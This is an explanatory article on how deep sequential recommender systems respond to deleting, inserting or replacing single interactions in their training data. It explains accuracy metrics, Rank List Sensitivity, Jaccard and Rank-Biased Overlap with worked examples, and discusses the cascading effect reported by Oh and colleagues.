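# Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems to Untargeted Interaction Perturbations

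## What an untargeted change to interaction data is

A recommender system is software that chooses which songs, films, products or other items an online service shows to each user. Most learn from interactions. An interaction is one record that a user did something with an item at a given time, such as a click, play, purchase or check-in at a café. Learning from interactions assumes that a service can infer what people prefer from what they did before, a premise that the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) states at the start.

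Such records contain errors and gaps, and outsiders can add false ones. A perturbation is a deletion, insertion or replacement of interactions in the data a recommender uses. It is untargeted when nobody is trying to promote or demote a chosen item and the effect being studied is on recommendations in general. A recommender is robust if it keeps working under such changes, which can mean either that its recommendations stay the same or that they stay equally good. This distinction matters in much of the subject.

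### How a sequential recommender learns

Much of the research concerns sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from their past interactions, taken in order. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced one of the standard models, SASRec, whose training procedure is typical of deep (many-layered neural network) sequential recommenders.

Kang and McAuley set aside each user's most recent interaction for the final test and the one before it for tuning. Everything earlier was training data. They cut or padded each history to a fixed length, 200 items for a dataset of film ratings and 50 for their other datasets. The model holds an embedding for every item, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. At each step $t$ in a history, the network combines the embeddings of the items so far into a single vector $\mathbf{h}_t$, a summary of the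 user at that point. SASRec does this with self-attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the earlier items most relevant to the next one. The score of item $i$ is then the dot product of the summary with that item's embedding:

$$z_t(i) = \mathbf{h}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i$$

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is small when the model's predictions are good. A common choice is cross-entropy. The model's scores are converted into probabilities that sum to one over all items, and the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the item the user chose next. SASRec originally used a loss that needs less computation because it compares the true next item with only one randomly drawn item. *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (2023) reports that SASRec performs better and trains much faster with cross-entropy over the full catalogue, although this requires a lot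 of computation when the catalogue is very large.

The computer processes the histories in small groups called mini-batches, each containing 128 histories in SASRec. After each mini-batch, it adjusts the embeddings and other parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and the next mini-batch starts from the adjusted values. Training makes many passes over the data.

After training, the model scores every item in the catalogue for a user. Sorting the items by score gives the rank list, and the first K are the top-K recommendations. The cross-entropy loss at each step depends on the score of the true next item and on the scores of all the other items taken together, so swapping the scores of two wrong items does not change the loss. A model can therefore predict next items well under many different orderings of the other items.

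### Next-item accuracy

Researchers usually judge a sequential recommender by how high it ranks the item the user chose next. Three metrics are common, and each is an average over test cases. In their definitions, $r$ is the rank of the true next item.

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages $1/r$.
- Recall@K is the share of cases in which the true item is in the top K.
- NDCG@K (normalized discounted cumulative gain) averages $1/\log_2(1+r)$ when $r \le K$ and counts zero otherwise, in the form that *Improving Transformer-based Sequential Recommenders through Preference Editing* (2021) gives for a single correct item.

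Suppose a test has three users, and the true next items come first, third and twelfth in their rank lists.

| User | Rank of true item | Reciprocal rank | In top 10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 0.472 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Some papers, including *S2-CAR* (2026), also cut MRR off at K, which would reduce the third user's 0.083 to zero and the average to 0.444. The pool of candidates matters more than this cutoff. Kang and McAuley ranked each true item against only 100 randomly drawn others, while Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, ranked it against the whole catalogue, a much harder test. Because of this difference, accuracy figures from different papers are often not comparable, though before-and-after figures within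 one paper are.

### Deleting, inserting and replacing

If a listener plays songs A, B, C, D and E in that order, a sequential recommender turns this one history into several training examples, each pairing the songs so far with the next song.

| Change | History | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | A B C D E | A→B, AB→C, ABC→D, ABCD→E |
| Delete C | A B D E | A→B, AB→D, ABD→E |
| Insert X after C | A B C X D E | A→B, AB→C, ABC→X, ABCX→D, ABCXD→E |
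| Replace C with X | A B X D E | A→B, AB→X, ABX→D, ABXD→E |

A single edit thus changes every example except those that end before it. Insertion and replacement also require choosing the new item, X. Oh and colleagues tried a random item, the most popular item and the least popular one.

Changing one interaction, one user or one item affects very different amounts of data. The largest dataset that Oh and colleagues used, from the music service LastFM, holds 1,293,103 plays by 980 users across 1,000 items. Deleting one interaction there removes less than a millionth of the records, while deleting one user removes about 1,320 records on average. Deleting one item removes about 1,290 on average and leaves gaps in many users' histories. The number of records lost with a user or item also depends on the dataset. In their data from the check-in service Foursquare, the average user has only about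 91 records and the average item about 34.

Other experiments make a small change to every user's history. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, removed between one and ten items from each. In their largest film dataset, which has 6,040 users, removing ten items per user deletes roughly 6% of the million records.

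### Aim, cause and timing

Attackers usually act through fake users, accounts they create to add interactions to the training data. *Spattack* (2025) makes the usual distinction between targeted attacks, which promote chosen items, and untargeted attacks, which degrade recommendation performance overall. The motives also tend to differ. A seller wants to promote one product, whereas *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the desire to damage a whole service to competition between platforms. The same paper describes SGLD, a 2016 method that pursues both general disruption and the promotion of a chosen item, with weights to balance the two.

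Untargeted changes can be accidental or deliberate. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) separates natural noise, meaning errors and ambiguities in ordinary behaviour, from malicious attacks. Natural noise is untargeted because it has no aim, while attacks may be targeted or untargeted. Noise is not chosen for the damage it does, whereas an attacker can search for the most damaging change within the limits of their knowledge and budget.

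The timing of a perturbation determines which users it affects. A perturbation made before training alters the model's parameters and can affect any user. A perturbation to the history that a trained model takes as input doesn't change the parameters, so it affects only the recommendations computed from that history. According to Zhang and colleagues, most robustness research concerns training, partly because some older types of recommender cannot handle new users until engineers update the model. A sequential recommender is open to both kinds of change. On a live service, one mistaken click may cause both, because it enters the user's current history and later the data for the next round of training. Experiments have to hold one of them fixed. Betello and colleagues, for example, altered only the training data and tested every model on the same unaltered items.

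### Where accidental changes come from

Mistaken clicks are the best-measured source of untargeted changes because advertisers pay for each click. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, studied how long people stayed on an advertiser's page after clicking an ad in a Yahoo mobile app. The times fell into groups, and for one ad the shortest group centred on about 1.8 seconds, too brief for any real interest. Kaplan and Shtoff (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, counted clicks as accidental if the visit lasted under three seconds. These made up 4.17% of all clicks and 6.37% of clicks on smartphones. Both figures are probably undercounts at that threshold, because the system had recorded visit times for only 13% of clicks and the analysis treated the rest as intentional. Rates for songs or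 films could well differ from those for ads.

Removing accidental clicks from the training data sometimes does harm. Tolomei and colleagues found that a click-prediction model trained without them raised the click-through rate by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. But Kaplan and Shtoff report that earlier attempts to filter them out did badly in live use, because the model then predicted too few clicks. They instead spread the weight of the accidental clicks over the ads that people had skipped, which raised revenue by 1.18%.

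Shared accounts put one person's choices into another person's history. A family television is the standard example. One interviewee in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) found Netflix's suggestions irrelevant because they mixed the tastes of two relatives. Gift purchases have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

Other accidents delete records. Many websites log a click by having the browser send a small request, called a web beacon, before the next page opens. *Tracking Users' Clicks and Submits* (Kohavi, Messner and colleagues, 2010) describes a trade-off in which waiting for the beacon slows the user down, but a shorter wait is usually thought to lose more records. Larger gaps appear when people use rival services. Betello and colleagues delete interactions from the beginning, middle or end of a user's history to represent three such cases.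 The first is a new subscriber whose early history is with a previous provider, the second is a subscriber who takes a break, and the third is one who has left and whose most recent interactions are on another service.

The literature often conflates noise with perturbation. Noise is a mismatch between a record and what the user really wanted, while a perturbation is a difference between two versions of a dataset. Deleting a click is a perturbation that makes the data cleaner if the click was a mistake and poorer if it was sincere, so there is no general reason to expect every perturbation to lower accuracy.

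### Two meanings of "untargeted"

"Untargeted" can refer to two outcomes. Wang and colleagues' survey and *Spattack* use it for an attack that lowers the overall quality of recommendations. Oh and colleagues use it for an attack that makes recommendations unstable for all users, so that everyone's rank list changes whether or not accuracy changes. They distinguish their work from earlier untargeted methods because those methods reduced accuracy without altering every user's list. Usage can be loose even within the survey. It classes the disruptive half of SGLD as degradation, although that half maximises the gap between predictions before and after the attack, and a large gap need not mean worse predictions.

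Recommendation lists can change while accuracy stays the same. In the table above, the second user's true next item ranked third. If it still ranks third after a perturbation but the other nine items in the top ten are all new, MRR, Recall@10 and NDCG@10 do not change, even though the user sees an almost entirely different page. Something close to this happens in practice. When Oh and colleagues deleted one random interaction and retrained a model, its MRR went from 0.8250 to 0.8241, although every user's rank list changed.

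Accuracy can also fall while most lists stay the same. Suppose 1,000 users' true next items all rank first, and a perturbation heavily disrupts the lists of 200 users, pushing their true items far down and out of the top ten, but leaves the other 800 lists unchanged. Recall@10 drops from 1.0 to 0.8. Accuracy can even fall with hardly any change to anyone's list. Swapping the top two items for all 1,000 users halves MRR, while each user still sees the same ten items. Because accuracy metrics are computed from the lists, accuracy cannot fall unless some lists change, though lists can change without accuracy falling.

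Definitions of robustness have the same ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues call a recommender robust if its performance stays within a set tolerance under every training-data perturbation up to a given size. If performance is measured by accuracy, a model could meet this definition even if the perturbation changed every user's recommendations.

### A bot that clicks at random

A bot that clicks at random around a shopping site targets no particular item, but popular items as a group could still rank higher afterward.

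Which items gain most from a bot's random clicks depends on how the bot picks them. If it makes 10,000 clicks spread evenly over a catalogue of 1,000 items, each item gains about ten. An item that had 5,000 clicks grows by 0.2%, while one that had five triples its count, so the relative gap between popular and obscure items narrows. But if the bot clicks on whatever the pages display, and the site displays popular items more often, those items get most of the new clicks. Human behaviour has a similar flaw. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (2026) lists position bias, the tendency to click on things because of where they appear, as a source of noisy interactions.

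The bot is still untargeted, because the same behaviour would have raised other items if those had been popular that week. Oh and colleagues' insertions of the most popular item are also untargeted, because they used that item only to disturb the recommendation lists.

Random clicks do not make an attack untargeted, however. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) classifies two early methods, RandomAttack and BandwagonAttack, as targeted promotion attacks, even though their fake users rate arbitrary or popular items. Those ratings disguise the promotion of one chosen item. The random bot's attack would also be targeted if the maker of the site's best-selling kettle ran it because it lifts best-sellers, though the click log might look exactly the same. The classification depends on how and why someone chose the changes. An experimenter knows both, but the operator of a live service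 usually has only the log. The operator can measure whether lists changed in general and whether particular items gained, but may never learn which effect anyone intended.

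## How to measure whether recommendation lists have changed

Accuracy metrics are a poor measure of how much recommendation lists have changed, because they depend only on the rank of each user's true next item. Changes can also cancel out when these metrics are averaged over users. If one user's true next item falls from first place to second and another's rises from second to first, MRR stays the same although both lists have changed. MRR also barely reflects changes far down a list, since an item that falls from 500th to 900th place loses less than 0.001 in reciprocal rank. Researchers therefore compare the lists directly.

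### Rank List Sensitivity

Oh and colleagues proposed Rank List Sensitivity (RLS), the average similarity of rank lists before and after a perturbation. An experimenter computes it in four steps.

1. Train a model $\Theta$ on the original data.
2. Perturb a copy of the data and train a second model $\Theta'$ on it, starting from the same initial parameters.
3. Have both models rank the items for every test instance, meaning a user's history up to some point, paired with the item that came next.
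4. Score the similarity of the two rank lists for each test instance and average the scores.

$$\text{RLS} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{X_n \in X_{\text{test}}} \text{similarity}\left(R_{\Theta}^{X_n}, R_{\Theta'}^{X_n}\right)$$

Here $X_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test instances, and $R_{\Theta}^{X_n}$ is the rank list that model $\Theta$ produces for instance $X_n$. A stable model scores close to 1, which makes "sensitivity" a confusing name. *FINEST* (Ustun et al., 2024), a later paper on making recommenders more stable, keeps the abbreviation but changes the name to Rank List Stability.

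Calculating RLS doesn't require the true next item, so an operator can compute it for current users before they make their next choice. But RLS doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations. A model that ranks the catalogue alphabetically for every user gets a perfect score of 1, so RLS means little without an accuracy figure.

The average depends on which test instances are used. By default, the public code of Oh and colleagues tests on the last 10% of each user's interactions. A listener with 2,000 plays therefore contributes about 200 lists and one with 50 plays about five, so heavy users dominate the average. Betello and colleagues test on one item per user, which gives every user equal weight. In both designs, an RLS of 0.5 could mean that everyone's list changed by a similar amount, or that half the users kept their lists and the other half got entirely new ones.

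RLS also needs a similarity function. Both groups use Jaccard similarity and Rank-Biased Overlap, which can give quite different impressions of the same change.

### Jaccard@K: how many items the lists share

Jaccard@K is the number of items that two top-K lists share, divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

$$\text{Jaccard@}K = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the original model recommends a, b, c, d, e to a user, in that order, and the retrained model recommends b, a, c, f, d. The lists share four items (a, b, c and d) and contain six distinct items, so Jaccard@5 is 4/6, or 0.667.

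The score is lower than the share of items that survive, because each replacement removes an item from the overlap and adds one to the combined set. Two lists of length $K$ with $s$ items in common contain $2K - s$ distinct items. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{2K \cdot \text{Jaccard@}K}{1 + \text{Jaccard@}K}$$

A Jaccard@10 of 0.275 therefore means about 4.3 shared items out of ten.

| Shared items out of 10 | Jaccard@10 |
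|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.818 |
| 7 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.053 |

This conversion is exact for one pair of lists. Applied to an average over users, it overestimates the average number of shared items whenever some lists changed more than others. If half the users keep all ten items and the other half keep none, the average Jaccard@10 is 0.5. The formula converts that to 6.7 shared items, but the true average is five.

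Jaccard@K ignores the order of items within the top K and everything below it. An item that moves from tenth place to first does not change Jaccard@10, but one that drops from tenth to eleventh counts as lost. The cutoff also varies between papers. Oh and colleagues (2024) use 10, and Betello and colleagues use 20.

### Rank-Biased Overlap: agreement weighted toward the top

Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) takes order into account. William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced it in 2010 for comparing rankings of indefinite length. Imagine someone comparing two lists from the top. They look at the first item of each, then the first two, then the first three, and at each depth $d$ they note the agreement, which is the share of the first $d$ items that both lists contain. After each depth they continue with probability $p$ and stop otherwise. RBO is the agreement they can expect to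 see at the depth where they stop:

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{d=1}^{N} w_d\, a_d, \qquad w_d = (1-p)\,p^{d-1}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of items in the catalogue, $a_d$ is the agreement at depth $d$, and the weight $w_d$ is the probability of stopping at exactly that depth. With $p = 0.9$, which Oh and colleagues recommend, the comparison stops after ten items on average.

The two example lists give the following figures, with the sum cut off at depth 5.

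| Depth | Original | Retrained | Shared | Agreement | Weight | Weight × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 0.00 | 0.1000 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | a b | b a | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | a b c | b a c | 3 | 1.00 | 0.0810 | 0.0810 |
| 4 | a b c d | b a c f | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0729 | 0.0547 |
| 5 | a b c d e | b a c f d | 4 | 0.80 | 0.0656 | 0.0525 |
| Total | | | | | 0.4095 | 0.2782 |

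The RBO is 0.278. Swapping a and b accounts for most of the loss, lowering RBO by 0.100 because it reduces the agreement at depth 1 to zero. The arrival of f lowers RBO by only about 0.031, spread over depths 4 and 5. If an app shows all five songs on one screen, the listener would probably notice f more than the swap, so Jaccard@5 is the better measure. If the app plays the first song automatically, the swap matters more, and RBO gives it more weight.

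### Finite RBO

A score of 0.278 looks low for lists that share four of their five items. The reason is in the weights. They add up to 1 only over an endless list, and the first five add up to 0.410, so even two identical lists would score no more than 0.410 at this depth. Betello and colleagues pointed out this flaw and proposed Finite RBO as a repair. It rescales the score so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

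$$\text{FRBO@}k = \frac{\text{RBO@}k - \min \text{RBO@}k}{\max \text{RBO@}k - \min \text{RBO@}k}$$

RBO@$k$ is the sum cut off at depth $k$. It is highest for identical lists, where every agreement equals 1. What remains is a geometric series:

$$\max \text{RBO@}k = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1} = 1 - p^k$$

The minimum is zero as long as the catalogue has at least $2k$ items, because the two lists can then be completely different. In a smaller catalogue some overlap is unavoidable. With eight items in total, two lists of five must share at least two. Betello and colleagues give a formula for this case too, but its sum runs to the end of the catalogue instead of stopping at depth $k$, so it is correct only for lists that contain every item. For the eight-item catalogue with $p = 0.9$, their formula gives a minimum of 0.159, and the correct value is 0.026. The slip rarely matters, because real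 catalogues are far larger than the lists and the minimum is then zero. Finite RBO becomes

$$\text{FRBO@}k = \frac{\text{RBO@}k}{1 - p^k}$$

For the example, 0.278 divided by 0.410 is 0.679, close to the Jaccard of 0.667.

The correction matters more when the sum stops at a shallow depth. At depth 20, the cutoff in the experiments by Betello and colleagues, identical lists score only 0.878 with $p = 0.9$, so an uncorrected score understates stability by about an eighth. The formula in Oh and colleagues' 2024 paper sums over the whole catalogue. With 1,000 items, identical lists fall short of 1 by only $0.9^{1000}$, so the correction makes no practical difference.

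Betello and colleagues also considered two alternatives. One is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation that compares how two rankings order each pair of items. It assumes that both rankings contain the same items, which is true of full rank lists but often not of top-K lists. It also gives a swap at the bottom of the catalogue as much weight as one at the top.

Average overlap is the average of the agreements at each depth down to a cutoff. It can fall when a deeper cutoff reveals more agreement. For example, the lists a, b, c and a, d, b have agreements of 1, 0.5 and 0.667 at depths 1, 2 and 3. Going from depth 2 to depth 3 raises the agreement but lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.72. Finite RBO has the same weakness, because dividing by $1 - p^k$ turns it into a weighted average. With $p = 0.9$, it falls from 0.76 to 0.73 on the same lists. Uncorrected RBO never falls with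 depth, but Finite RBO loses this advantage in exchange for a top score of 1. Finite RBO scores at different cutoffs are therefore not comparable.

### What unrelated lists would score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated lists would get. For RBO, this baseline depends heavily on $p$.

Suppose two lists order the same $N$ items at random and independently. Any item in the first $d$ places of one list has a $d/N$ chance of being in the first $d$ places of the other, so the expected agreement at depth $d$ is $d/N$. RBO is the expected agreement at the stopping depth, and with $p = 0.9$ the average stopping depth is ten. For a large catalogue the baseline is therefore

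$$E[\text{RBO}] \approx \frac{1}{(1-p)N} = \frac{10}{N}$$

This comes to 0.01 for 1,000 items. Jaccard@10 has a similarly low baseline of about 0.005, because two random top-ten lists from 1,000 items share 0.1 items on average.

The baseline is far higher, about 0.5, when $p$ is close to 1 and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Every depth then counts equally, so RBO becomes the average overlap of the full lists. For random lists, agreement rises steadily from nearly 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, where both lists contain the whole catalogue, so it averages about 0.5. Without rescaling, the baseline for 1,000 items never exceeds roughly 0.3, whatever the value of $p$.

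The figures below are for full lists of 1,000 items, except those in the second column, which give the Finite RBO of the two five-item example lists.

| $p$ | Example lists | Weight on the first ten depths | Unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.679 | 65% | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.707 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.710 | 1% | 0.50 |

### Which value of p the published scores use

To interpret a published RBO score, a reader needs to know the value of $p$ used to compute it. Oh and colleagues' public code is in a repository named after their perturbation method, CASPER. Its instructions list the number of training passes, the batch size, the learning rate and several other settings, but not $p$. Readers can look for it in src/lstm.py, which contains the evaluation code.

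When a paper or its code omits $p$, it is risky to assume 0.9, because defaults differ across RBO software. *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a documentation page for the search research toolkit PyTerrier, gives a default of 0.99, and at least one Python package returns the equal-weight average unless the user sets $p$.

The weighting greatly affects what an RBO score means. Suppose a perturbation swaps a user's first ten recommendations with the next ten and leaves the other 980 items in place. The user sees ten new items, so Jaccard@10 is zero. RBO is 0.25 with $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 with equal weights. A published RBO of 0.99 would be strong evidence of stable recommendations if it was computed with $p = 0.9$, but almost no evidence about the visible page if it was computed with equal weights.

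Lower scores are also ambiguous because their meaning depends on the baseline. An RBO of 0.6 is far above a baseline of 0.01, but only a fifth of the way from a baseline of 0.5 to perfect agreement. Scores well below 0.5 would suggest that the software did not use equal weights, since with equal weights the two models would have to rank the catalogue in partly opposite orders to score that low.

Comparisons of RBO scores are more reliable within one paper, provided $p$ is the same throughout. If one model scores higher than another under the same perturbation, its lists changed less by that paper's measure, although a different $p$ could reverse the order. Comparing RBO scores between papers is risky unless both state $p$, the depth and whether they rescaled the scores. Jaccard@K depends only on K, so it is safer to compare.

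Random lists are also a weak baseline. Two models trained on the same service's data will usually both favour popular items, so their lists overlap for reasons unrelated to stability. A more informative baseline is the similarity between the original model's lists and those it produces after retraining on unchanged data with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

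### Robustness as a limit on lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues state their definition of robustness, a limit on how much performance may change, in formal terms. Let $D^+$ be the training data, $D^-$ the test data and $\Delta$ a perturbation, and let $f_{D^+}(D^-)$ stand for the test performance of a model trained on $D^+$. The recommender is robust if

$$\left|f_{D^+}(D^-) - f_{D^+ + \Delta}(D^-)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| \le \delta$$

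where $\delta$ is the largest perturbation considered and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable change in performance. Because of the absolute value, a recommender also fails the test if a perturbation improves its accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$, as could happen when the deleted records were mistaken clicks.

Identical rank lists guarantee identical accuracy, but accuracy can also stay the same when the lists change. Partial stability guarantees only some metrics. If Jaccard@10 is 1 for every user, Recall@10 cannot change, but MRR can, because the ten items may appear in a new order. Oh and colleagues (2024) aim for the strictest form of stability, in which every item in the catalogue keeps its exact rank for every test instance.

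The survey's definition also covers every perturbation up to the size limit, whereas RLS describes only the one that the experimenter tried. Testing every case is rarely feasible. Checking every single deletion from the LastFM dataset would take 1,293,103 training runs. Betello and colleagues report an average of 1.5 hours for their own experiments, and at that rate one machine would need about 220 years. Experiments can show that a model is not robust by finding one harmful perturbation, but showing that none exists requires a proof. Certified intersection size provides this type of guarantee. It is the number of a user's recommended items proven to survive any attack with a given number of fake users.

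Zhang and colleagues also describe an older usage that divides robustness into three properties. Efficiency means a method works well when its assumptions hold. Stability means small deviations from them have little effect, and non-breakdown means large deviations do not make performance collapse. Deleting one interaction and measuring RLS tests stability in this sense, with rank lists as the output. Removing ten items from every user's history and measuring accuracy is closer to a test of non-breakdown.

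### Stability when new ratings agree with the predictions

Gediminas Adomavicius and Jingjing Zhang used "stability" differently when studying recommenders that predict ratings, such as how many stars a user would give a film. They asked whether a system's predictions stay consistent when it receives new ratings that exactly match its earlier predictions.

Suppose a system predicts that a user will give one film four stars and a second film two stars. The user watches the first film and gives it four stars, as predicted, so there is little reason to change the prediction for the second. If the system predicts four stars for the second film after retraining, its earlier predictions were inconsistent with each other. To test for this, the experimenter adds some of the system's own predictions to the data as if they were real ratings, retrains the system, and measures how far the remaining predictions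 move on average.

The added ratings contain nothing unexpected, so any change in the output comes from the algorithm. The perturbations behind RLS are usually deletions, random items or deliberately disruptive changes, so some change in response may be reasonable. The outputs measured also differ. If every predicted rating rises by 0.3 stars, the order of the films stays the same and RLS would be 1. If two films are predicted at 4.01 and 4.00 stars, a shift of 0.02 in one of them can swap their order.

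Comparing raw scores makes little sense for many sequential recommenders. In a model trained with cross-entropy, adding the same number to all of a user's item scores changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking. Two models' scores can therefore differ for every item even when their recommendations are identical.

A third idea is predictive churn, which Oh and colleagues describe as the change in a deployed model's predictions after engineers retrain it on more recent data. An operator can measure churn in recommendations by comparing last week's lists with this week's, using the same similarity functions. But a week of new data contains information about what people now want, so some of the change is an improvement. Perturbing a fixed dataset leaves out this new behaviour, which makes changes easier to attribute to the perturbation or the training process.

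## What happens when one interaction is changed

In January 2022, Sejoon Oh and Srijan Kumar of the Georgia Institute of Technology posted a preprint, *Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems to Untargeted Interaction Perturbations*. They studied how changing a single interaction in the training data affects all users' recommendations. They treated this largely as an attack problem and looked for the interaction that would do the most damage if changed.

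Berk Ustun and Julian McAuley joined them for a revision, which appeared at the CIKM conference later that year as *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*. The revision instead used the search for a highly disruptive interaction to measure how unstable a model is, whether the change comes from an attacker, a logging fault or a mistaken tap. This framing needs less proof than an attack paper does, because it only requires showing that the change alters the output, not that an outsider could make it.

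### The experiment

Oh and colleagues tested four models that predict a user's next item but represent the past differently.

- The LSTM model reads a history one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it.
- LatentCross also keeps a running memory, and multiplies in context such as the time of each interaction.
- TiSASRec uses self-attention, like SASRec, but also takes account of the time between interactions.
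- JODIE keeps an embedding for every user as well as every item, and updates both whenever a user interacts with an item.

The experiments used four datasets, of which LastFM is by far the largest. The Foursquare data contains 192,602 check-ins by 2,106 users at 5,597 places, and the Reddit data contains 134,489 posts by 4,675 users in 953 forums. The fourth dataset records edits to Wikipedia pages.

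For each combination of model and dataset, they changed one interaction and measured RLS, using the same seed for both rounds of training. Fixing the seed matters because a new seed alone can heavily reorder the lists. Betello and colleagues found this for two sequential recommenders, and *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports it for a model that matches drug molecules to proteins.

After one random change, the average RBO was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, while MRR moved by less than 0.001. The models predicted the next item about as well as before, but they ordered the rest of the catalogue differently.

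The paper's best-known claim is that changing one interaction of one user alters the recommendation lists of all users. Taken literally, this claim is easy to satisfy, because a list of 1,000 items counts as changed even if only the items at ranks 800 and 801 swap places. The RBO scores are better evidence because they reflect how much the lists changed. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 are both compatible with the claim, but 0.75 indicates much more instability.

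### How one record reaches every user

A user who has never heard of the altered song can still get a different list, because all users share the same item embeddings and network weights. The cross-entropy loss makes the connection especially direct. For one training example, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the embedding of item $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{e}_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{h}_t$$

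where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true next item and 0 for every other item. No probability is exactly zero, so each example moves the embedding of every item in the catalogue, raising the score of the true item and lowering the others. Deleting one example removes a small push from all of them. With a loss that compares the true item with only a few others, fewer embeddings move at first, and the change reaches the rest through later updates.

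Changing one interaction initially shifts the model's parameters very little. Oh and colleagues' public code defaults to a learning rate of 0.001 and mini-batches of 1,024. In the simplest form of gradient descent, each update is the learning rate times the average gradient over the batch, so one example contributes about a millionth of its own gradient. A shift of that size could swap two items with nearly identical scores, but it could not rearrange a top-ten list.

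Oh and colleagues' explanation is that the differences build up over updates. After the first altered mini-batch, the two models have slightly different parameters. They therefore compute slightly different gradients on the next mini-batch, even though its data is the same for both, and so on through training. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two models' parameters after update $t$, then for small differences and identical data

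$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The difference shrinks in directions where the loss curves upward (provided the learning rate is small), stays the same where the loss is flat, and grows where it curves downward. Deep networks have losses with all three kinds of direction.

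Even slow growth is enough, because training involves so many updates. With 90% of the Foursquare interactions used for training, one pass takes about 170 mini-batches of 1,024, and the code's default of 50 passes gives about 8,500 updates. A difference that grew by only 0.1% per update would end up nearly 5,000 times larger. The altered record is also used in every pass, so it perturbs the model again each time.

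This explains why the parameters move apart but not why accuracy stays the same, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the training objective. Training keeps pushing up the true item's score but leaves the order of all the other items undetermined, so the gradual drift in the parameters can reorder them without raising the loss.

Training also partly constrains the order of the other items. A song that is the wrong answer for one listener may be the right one for another listener with a similar history. Because the two listeners have similar summary vectors, training on the second affects where the song ranks for the first. This may be why the lists remain fairly similar after a single change. The order is probably least settled among items that rarely come next in any similar history, since few training examples affect their ranking. Oh and colleagues relate the effect of a single change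 to predictive multiplicity, in which several models fit the same data almost equally well but make different predictions for individual cases.

### The cascading effect

If differences build up during training, a change near the beginning should have more time to spread than one near the end. Oh and colleagues tested this by changing interactions at different points in the data. They trained on mini-batches in time order, so each pass began with the oldest interactions. For LatentCross on Foursquare, the RBO after deleting one interaction depended strongly on that interaction's position.

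| Deleted interaction | RBO | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.856 | 0.144 |
| Random | 0.934 | 0.066 |
| Late | 0.961 | 0.039 |

Deleting an early interaction changed the recommendation lists more than twice as much as deleting a random one and nearly four times as much as deleting a late one, measured by how far the score fell below perfect. Oh and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

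A more mundane explanation is that deleting a record moves every later record forward by one place, which changes the contents of all the mini-batches after it. The following example has nine records in mini-batches of three.

| Deleted record | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 9 |

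Deleting record 2 changes all three batches, while deleting record 8 changes only the last. On Foursquare, an early deletion would change about 170 mini-batches in each pass, making it a much larger intervention than a late one even without any cascade.

Replacing an interaction's item avoids this problem because the number of records stays the same and every other record keeps its place. With replacement, Oh and colleagues still found that early changes disrupted the lists most and late ones least. Shifted batches therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although they may add to the effect of deletions.

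The number of remaining updates cannot be the whole explanation either, if LatentCross trained for as many passes as the public code does by default. A change in the first mini-batch affects training from update 1, and a change in the last mini-batch of the first pass affects it from about update 170. Some 8,300 updates remain after that, so the early change has only about 2% more time to grow. If the cascade depends on position, something about the first pass must be special. One possibility is that the parameters start from random values and change fastest at the beginning, so a small early difference may cause the two models to diverge.

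Another possibility is that an early edit changes more training examples. With a maximum history length of 50, replacing a user's first item changes the input for up to 50 later examples, while replacing the last training item changes only the example in which that item is the correct answer. Replacement keeps the batch boundaries the same but still changes all those inputs, so it does not rule out this explanation.

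An experiment could separate the two explanations by editing the first interactions of people who joined the service late. These interactions are early in each person's history but late in the time-ordered data. If editing them disrupts the recommendation lists as much as editing the oldest interactions in the data, the number of altered examples is the better explanation. If editing them has little effect, the timing of the updates matters more.

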